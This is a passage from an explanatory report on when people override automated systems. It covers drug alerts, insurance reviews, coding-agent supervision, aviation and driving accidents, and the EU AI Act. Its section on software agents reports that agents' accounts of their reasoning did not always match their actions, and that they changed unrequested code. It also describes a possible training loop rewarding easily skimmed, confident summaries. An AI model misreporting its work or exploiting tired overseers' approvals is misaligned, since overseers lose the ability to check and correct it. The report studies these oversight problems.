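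An evaluator also has to know why people overrode the system. If they disagreed with how cautious its cut-off was, as the Wisconsin judge may have done, the remedy may be to move the cut-off. If they had facts that the system lacked, the designer could add those facts or leave the decision to the people who have them. A shortage of places, a supervisor's approval or the fear of blame can also change the override rate, and setting a target for that rate would not fix any of these.

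Agencies could collect much of this information as they work. They could record each staff member's judgment before she sees the recommendation, record her reason for any override, and assign cases to staff at random. Where checking would do little harm, they could follow up a random sample of the cases that would otherwise have no known outcome, such as reports that a call worker decided not to investigate.

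## Records of overrides in hospitals, firms and work with AI agents

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of their tool's recommendations. In some hospitals, doctors override nearly all the drug-safety alerts they see, while people who supervise software agents approve nearly all of the agents' requests. Both the doctors and the supervisors see a system's output and click to accept or reject it.

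### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, hospital software checks the order against the patient's record. It interrupts her with an alert if it finds a recorded allergy, a risky combination or an unusual dose. She can cancel the order, or override the alert and continue, often by picking a reason from a list.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. The overall rate is slightly above the range of 44% to 97% in a recent systematic review of allergy alerts that the paper cites.

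Many of these overrides were probably right. In Birmingham, only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% this was after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the software could leave out 52% to 70% of its alerts by presuming that these patients tolerate the drug. But the records they used don't show that these patients took the drug without a reaction. An earlier doctor may also have given it after dismissing the same alert out of habit.

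Other researchers have asked clinicians to judge whether each override was justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The share of overrides that assessors considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts it was at least 63.4%, but for alerts about drug combinations it ranged from 0% to 95%. Assessors within a study usually agreed with one another, but each study had its own criteria, so some of this variation may come from the assessors' standards rather than the doctors' decisions. The five studies that examined harm to patients all linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

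Overrides can leave patients worse off overall even when most of them are justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts about drug combinations. Doctors accepted 40% of the remaining 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate, or about 2.1 good overrides for each bad one. If wrongly dismissing an alert does more than 2.1 times as much harm as needlessly obeying one, these overrides did more harm than good. The harm ratio could easily be that high, since some of the bad overrides exposed patients to a dangerous fall in blood pressure, whereas obeying a needless alert may only mean choosing another drug. Clinicians who overrode alerts less often may have had a better record.

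### How false alarms wear down attention

Suppose that 2% of alerts warn of a real danger. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread is right 98 times out of 100 and saves time on each one. She may never hear about the two real dangers, because the patient came to no harm or fell ill after she had gone home. Her experience therefore encourages her not to read alerts, and after enough of them she may develop alert fatigue, which means dismissing true alerts as quickly as false ones.

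The Birmingham figures fit this account. A patient's earlier use of a drug is one of the best reasons to override an allergy alert, yet prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% for patients with no record of it. Some of the second group may have taken the drug elsewhere, but it is unlikely that nearly all had. Doctors at the hospital also told Masud and colleagues informally that they anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common recorded reason, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", is therefore weak evidence that prescribers took precautions.

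Doctors respond differently to some narrower alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 such alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before and about 4% when the patient had not. These clinicians distinguished between patients, which the Birmingham prescribers apparently did not. The hospitals and drugs differed, so the number of alerts may not be the only reason for the difference.

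More accurate alerts may not be enough to restore clinicians' attention. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, most marked as high severity, and found the content appropriate in 82.7%. But a doctor may already know the information in a correct drug warning. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* also cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a visit produced more of them.

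Hospitals can also make some alerts harder to dismiss. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the orders they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so how hard an alert was to dismiss explains only part of the difference. A stopped order doesn't show that the doctor agreed with the alert, and an alert that is hard to override will also block correct orders.

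### Insurance reviews that take seconds

Insurance reviewers may agree with software as quickly as doctors dismiss alerts. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims when the test or treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have been signing rejections in bulk.

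Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software checks the billing codes for common, low-cost procedures so that doctors get paid faster, and that the review does not deny anyone care because it comes after treatment. This is a fair point about the size of the harm, although a patient may still receive a bill she cannot pay. Cigna's reply leaves open whether the doctors used any judgment. The review times do not show that the rejections were wrong, since a simple matching rule may often be right.

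Hospital prescribers who override alerts and insurance doctors who sign off on software's rejections may both be under pressure and choosing whichever click completes the task. A prescriber has already chosen a drug when the alert interrupts her, and overriding it lets her carry on. An insurance doctor with a batch of rejections ready to sign can finish by agreeing. If this explanation is right, one office could ignore its software while another obeys it, even if the staff trust machines equally. Nobody has tested this by changing which click completes the task in the same workplace, and fear of blame or cost targets could also be involved.

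### Skill lost through routine use

A break may help a tired reviewer, but it will not restore a lost skill. The best-known recent evidence of such a loss is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after.

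The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the two groups contained different patients, and the later group may have had fewer growths to find. In the second period, the doctors were also doing AI-assisted examinations as well as unaided ones, so they were busier and may have hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn. The doctors may instead have picked up a habit that is easier to drop, such as waiting for the software to highlight something. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI for several months, and then tested everyone unaided, would help separate these explanations.

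Even if the loss is real, hospitals should not necessarily remove the AI, because patients could still do better with a less skilled doctor and good software than with a skilled doctor alone. The danger comes when the software fails or is unavailable and the doctor has to override it or work without it. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the same worry about a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none herself. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots get. It makes the same argument as Bainbridge and offers no measurements of lawyers.

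### When local knowledge pays

Firms can measure the effect of overrides in money. In the car-parts experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha described earlier, merchants overrode the tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, and profitability fell by an average of 5.77%, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report. But overrides helped on products with growing sales. A merchant may know, for example, that garages have started asking for a new part, whereas for an old product in decline, the tool has years of sales data and the merchant may have little to add. The retailer could therefore have let merchants override recommendations only for products with growing sales.

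Workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had a clearer advantage over the software that recommended a box for each order, because it did not account for whether items could fold or compress. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research by Sun and colleagues, who observed that workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended. A worker holding a padded jacket can feel that it compresses, and finds out within seconds whether a smaller box will close.

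The same workers sometimes chose larger boxes than the software recommended. Sun and colleagues suspected that they did this to save themselves effort, at a cost to the company. A worker's private information helps the employer only if the worker uses it for the employer's purposes. The log records only that the worker chose a different box, whether the choice served the employer or the worker. The researchers then changed the recommendations that workers were more than 50% likely to overrule. Departures fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The overrides were useful as data because they showed where the software was missing something.

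Merchants get much slower and less clear feedback than packers. If a product sells out, the merchant may not know whether her forecast was too low or a competitor closed. De Véricourt and Gurkan, whose model Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also summarise, consider a decision maker who gets feedback on a machine's accuracy only when she acts, such as a doctor who finds out whether patients have a disease only if she sends them for a biopsy. Even a perfectly rational person in this position may never learn how good the machine is, and may go on overruling it indefinitely.

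### How developers supervise software agents

An AI agent that writes software can read and change a project's files, run commands and test the result with little or no help. It is an acting system, though many products ask the user's permission before certain steps. The user is therefore overseeing the agent while trying to get her own work done.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee AI agents. Much of the oversight took place before the agent wrote anything. Developers listed files it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, broke large jobs into small ones, and drafted and debated plans with the agent. Afterwards they read its code, ran tests or asked another AI to check it.

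The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, because small tasks finished quickly and the agent's account of its reasoning did not always match what it was doing. One developer said that interrupting to correct an agent that had gone off course did not get it back on track, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Reading the code afterwards was hard too, because the developers had not written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" trying to change something as small as a font size. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, it might alter other parts of the program, so they felt they had to review everything again. Many took shortcuts. They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, accepted code that passed its tests, and skimmed the rest. They tended to trust the agent in programming languages they didn't know, even though they were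 least able to notice a mistake there.

Developers checked the agent's work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One who worked on a large shared system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Interviews can supply reasons that a log of clicks leaves out, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to tell. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nobody checked how many lines the interviewees had read. Agents have also become much more capable since 2025, and people now give them longer tasks, which may make live monitoring more worthwhile.

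### What users approve and when they interrupt

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published figures from its own logs. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

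Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users approve each step and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Not every interruption overrides a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. An AI model inferred these reasons from the conversations, so they may differ from users' actual reasons.

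Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single step but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission requests switched off.

This low override rate, like any other, may reflect safe steps rather than careless users. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably routine, but infers that many users approve them by reflex. Its better evidence is a test in which paid participants stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The company was also defending its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, and these figures support that decision.

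### Why approving every step loses its force

Suppose an agent sends a developer 200 requests for approval in a day, and one of them is dangerous. If she spends a minute on each, she needs three hours and 20 minutes, and may lose most of the time the agent was meant to save. At five seconds each she needs 17 minutes, but five seconds may not be enough to see what a long command does. If she approves everything unread, she is right 199 times out of 200. She is in the same position as the doctor with the allergy alerts, except that she clicks "approve" to carry on.

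Single steps are also hard to judge out of context. A command to delete a folder may clear out unneeded files or destroy a week's work, depending on what the agent did ten steps earlier. People seem to stop controlling each step as the number of steps grows. Across the wider range of agents that Anthropic examined, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

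A plan puts the steps in context and requires one decision instead of 200. Users also see it before any code exists, when changing course takes less work. This may be why they reject plans so much more often than single steps. Many of those rejections must come from changes of mind or matters of taste, though, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. A plan also describes only what the agent intends to do, so the developers who took plans as proof of what had happened were relying on the agent to follow them.

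Reviewing finished work shows what the agent did and lets the developer judge related changes together, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a database or emailing a customer. Developers could combine the methods by approving the plan, reviewing the result, and requiring permission in between only for actions that they cannot undo. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the developer with 200 requests would see one or two a day and would have time to read them. However, the software must recognise these actions, and any it misses would go ahead without her permission.

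### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of current agents weakens people's ability to oversee them. Constant requests tire users, the volume of output exceeds what they can read, and handing over the work erodes the skill they need to check it. The paper also warns that if developers train agents on users' approvals as a sign of success, tired users may end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version would then be harder to oversee, even if nobody intended it.

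Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the work is under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some do. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, and they describe the training loop as a possibility, not something they observed.

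The closest thing to a test over time comes from open-source software, where people review proposed changes before they enter a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of agent-written code over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

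Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But the comments are a poor measure of inspection. The agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved, and a reviewer who reads every line of better code will also find less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of reviewers' comments on agent-written code, calls the shift in approvals small and notes that half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which makes a decline in effort hard to detect.

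The time records are just as ambiguous. The typical delay between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long the review itself took. To tell whether people approved code out of habit or because it deserved their trust, researchers would need to know how many faults were in the code approved early and late. Yu and colleagues had no measure of those faults.

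## Accident investigations: what failed intervention looks like

Unlike researchers who study approval logs, accident investigators start from a known failure, which they can often reconstruct from recorders, radar and video. Their job is usually to explain the accident rather than to assign fault. US law keeps National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a court often decides who is responsible for an accident, using different evidence and with different aims.

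### Überlingen: a controller against a collision-avoidance system

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues spoken instructions to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, the units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

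*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructs the collision between a Tupolev and a Boeing. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began to descend, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. A co-pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS said "climb", but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his order and told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS issued a stronger instruction to climb, and the co-pilot objected again. Both aircraft were still descending when they collided, and all 71 people on board the two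 aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew had watched the Boeing on their display for more than a minute and had seen it through the window. But it was dark and the aircraft were closing at over 700 knots, so they could not have avoided the Boeing by eye. The BFU thinks they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. This resembles the anchoring in some of the time-pressure experiments, where people in a hurry stayed close to their first answer. The airline's manual did not make clear which instruction to follow, because it prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator, because their simulators did not have it.

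Overriding TCAS was wrong mainly because it had coordinated its instructions, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller's order would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, but the Boeing's captain was correctly obeying TCAS and descending too. Suppose each crew independently does the opposite of its instruction in 10% of encounters. Exactly one crew will then disobey in 18% of encounters (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so both aircraft will climb or both will descend.

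A controller could in principle coordinate the crews himself, but this one did not have time. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he missed the message, partly because another aircraft was calling him on a second frequency.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless complying would be too dangerous. International aviation rules now require this. Deference is the safer policy even though it will sometimes make a crew give up a better manoeuvre, because the crew has only seconds to recognise such a case and a mistake endangers both aircraft. The exception for danger lets crews act on some facts that TCAS lacks.

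The BFU named the controller's late order and the crew's decision as immediate causes. It also blamed contradictory international rules and the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, which for years had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested. Maintenance that night had disabled the controller's visual collision alert and his main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide was the most widely criticised party and that it accepted criticism of its training and safety management. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers, over the deaths in the crash.

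### Boeing 737 MAX: fighting a function nobody had mentioned

Unlike the Tupolev's crew, who knew what TCAS was and chose not to follow it, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 did not know that the system they were fighting existed. Their Boeing 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta in October 2018, killing 189 people. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

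Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, traced the first crash to MCAS, a function that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high (*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019). The sensor was faulty, MCAS relied on it alone, and Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The crew could feel the nose going down, but they also had to deal with false warnings about speed and height. The captain used a switch on his control column to bring the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later.

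The captain was right to override MCAS, and he succeeded each time. But he was reversing its actions one by one, when he needed to stop it from acting. He could have done that with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used. The manual prescribed those switches for a motor that runs without stopping, but he saw the motor stop repeatedly because MCAS kept pausing.

After the first crash, Boeing reminded airlines of this procedure. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand and bring the nose up. They appear to have restored the power to get the motor's help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing about MCAS and how to turn it off was not enough to save them, because they also needed an override that worked at that speed.

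In the 737 MAX accidents, the opacity came from secrecy. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that congressional investigators accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots. In their final report, summarised in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the investigators blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan. But Indonesian investigators had also found that a single faulty sensor could trigger a function unknown to the crew.

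Boeing's later design changes support this diagnosis. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said that MCAS would now turn on only if two sensors agreed, would never push harder than a pilot could overcome with the control column, and would act only once in response to a false reading, so a pilot would not have to override it repeatedly.

### Patriot batteries: about a minute to disbelieve an icon

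American Patriot batteries fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that they also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That would make two of the 11 targets friendly, which matches the 18% friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable.

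Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon for the Tornado indicated a missile that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The operators sent a coded signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The British military inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

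Holding fire would therefore have been right. But if the icon had been correct, the operators might have died by holding fire, and they had little on the screen to help them judge whether it was correct. If the system was right about nine of 11 targets, the odds that it was right were 4.5 to 1. By the override condition described earlier, and counting all mistakes as equally bad, holding fire would have improved the results only if operators were more than 4.5 times as likely to hold fire for a friendly aircraft as for an enemy missile. These odds are rough because the 11 targets exclude any friendly aircraft that operators recognised and spared.

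Better information existed elsewhere on the battlefield. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, criticised the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board also found that the batteries had too much autonomy and recommended giving operators a greater role in choosing targets.

Giving operators a greater role would help only if they were good at it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had warned of this kind of skill loss 20 years earlier.

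The official findings put most of the responsibility on the system and the institutions behind it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board calling the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and saying it was puzzled that nobody had ever mustered enough support for a robust fix.

### Tempe: a driver as the last safeguard

Unlike the Patriot operators, who were watching their screens, an Uber test driver in Tempe, Arizona, was looking away from the road on 18 March 2018 when her automated car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across it. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, and the driver's job was to take over if it made a mistake. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

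| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and withholds braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
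| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her during that second. If a collision was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the system still did not brake hard to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it identified the emergency would have cut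 the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. This assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, which the system's own limits on sudden braking would have prevented.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But in a closed-course test, the British research centre Thatcham found that the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down sharply before hitting it.

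Overriding the system was clearly right, and the driver had time to do it. When the system first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 350 feet away and nothing blocked the driver's view. With the braking force police estimated was possible on that road, the car needed about 70 feet to stop, so the driver had roughly four seconds to respond, longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the experiments described earlier. If she had relied on the alert, she would have had only 0.2 seconds, less than the shortest average in any of those experiments.

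The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone.

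The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The company had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in under a year. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months before the crash, which gave her more to do and left nobody else in the car to notice when she stopped doing it. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that the pedestrian, who had drugs in her blood, had crossed illegally.

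The criminal case involved only the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing the fault

A Florida jury had to divide the fault for a similar crash between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Electrek reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

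McGee should have braked, and he would have seen the need to if he had looked up. At that moment, the car's software had more of the relevant information than he did. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the software had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians. Tesla argued that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. If so, he had unintentionally disabled the part of the system that might have slowed the car.

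In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver, McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026) reports. Most of the roughly $243 million total was therefore meant to punish Tesla's conduct rather than to reflect its share of the fault.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million,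 including its $43 million share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also filed a brief for Tesla in July, and its *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

### Does blame fall on the nearest person?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) drew the idea of the moral crumple zone from several well-known accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system" (quoted in Memex's *Moral crumple zones*) while the operator takes the blame.

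The way blame fell in Tempe fits this idea well. Prosecutors charged only the driver, although Uber had designed the car to depend on her, disabled a safeguard and removed her colleague. It is less clear that she lacked control. She had to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happened, which experiments suggest people do badly. But she could have put her phone away, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. Uber did not escape blame entirely, since it settled with members of the victim's family within weeks.

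The 737 MAX case is nearly the reverse of Tempe. The pilots had far less control than the Tempe driver, because they didn't know what they were fighting, yet the official reports put the main responsibility on Boeing and its regulator. The Patriot findings also focused on the system and the training. In Benavides, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, who had chosen to reach for his phone, but Tesla was also held liable. At Überlingen, a grieving father blamed the controller, while the investigators and the court focused on management.

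Who gets the blame seems to depend partly on who is assigning it. Prosecutors often find it easier to prove a case against one person than against a company. Injured people have good reason to sue whoever can pay, which is usually the company. Safety investigators are supposed to look for causes that somebody can fix, and these are often in an organisation's rules or equipment. Elish was also writing about media coverage, which may blame the pilot or driver long before an official report appears. Five accidents are too few to test how often the person nearest the accident takes the blame, but they do show that this doesn't always happen, even when that person made a serious mistake.

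### Missing successes and hindsight

All five cases are in the record because somebody died, so they cannot show how often human operators catch a system's errors in time. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company's drivers said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Without a count of how often those drivers took over in time, nobody can say whether the failure in Tempe was unusual or just the first to happen with a pedestrian in the car's path.

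Studying only accidents can make a rule look better or worse than it is. The Überlingen collision is a vivid argument for obeying TCAS, but a single collision doesn't show how often crews have been right to disobey. The reason to obey is that TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, which would be true even if the collision had never happened.

Hindsight can also make the right decision look clearer than it was at the time. A reader of the Überlingen report knows that the Boeing was descending, so the co-pilot's objection sounds obviously right. The captain didn't know the Boeing was descending, and he had an order from a controller with radar, who had mentioned the other aircraft and then repeated the order. In Tempe, a police officer who drove the same car towards the crash site a few nights later could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew that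 someone would be there.

Investigators also choose where to look, so two investigations can draw different lists of causes from the same recordings without either being wrong. *Final Report*, a re-analysis of the Überlingen evidence, notes that the BFU concentrated on how the crews responded to TCAS when they might also have instructions from a controller. The re-analysis looked more closely at what had influenced how the controller dealt with the crews and neighbouring control centres.

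The Lion Air case shows what can happen when a successful override is not fully recorded. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault. They cut the power to the motor, flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, the airline did not fix the fault, and the next crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning.

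## What the law requires of overseers and who pays for errors

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses benefit claims, and AI in products such as medical devices. The Act shows what legislators expect overseers to be able to do. It is not evidence that oversight works, but experiments have tested several of those expectations.

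### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

The Act calls the company that supplies a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

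An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected performance. Even large faults may be hard to notice. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants mentioned unprompted that the software had got worse, although by the end it was wrong every time. A hospital that tracked how often its doctors disagreed with the software would probably notice the decline sooner than any one doctor would.

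The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not change what she does. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, warning participants about a biased AI did not measurably change how much they followed it. The warning was about discrimination rather than automation bias in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about Article 14.

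The third ability is to interpret the system's output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. For the doctor with the digital stethoscope, this would mean knowing how many patients with a "normal" reading turn out to be ill. Article 14 does not specify what an overseer should be able to work out from an explanation. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference on average.

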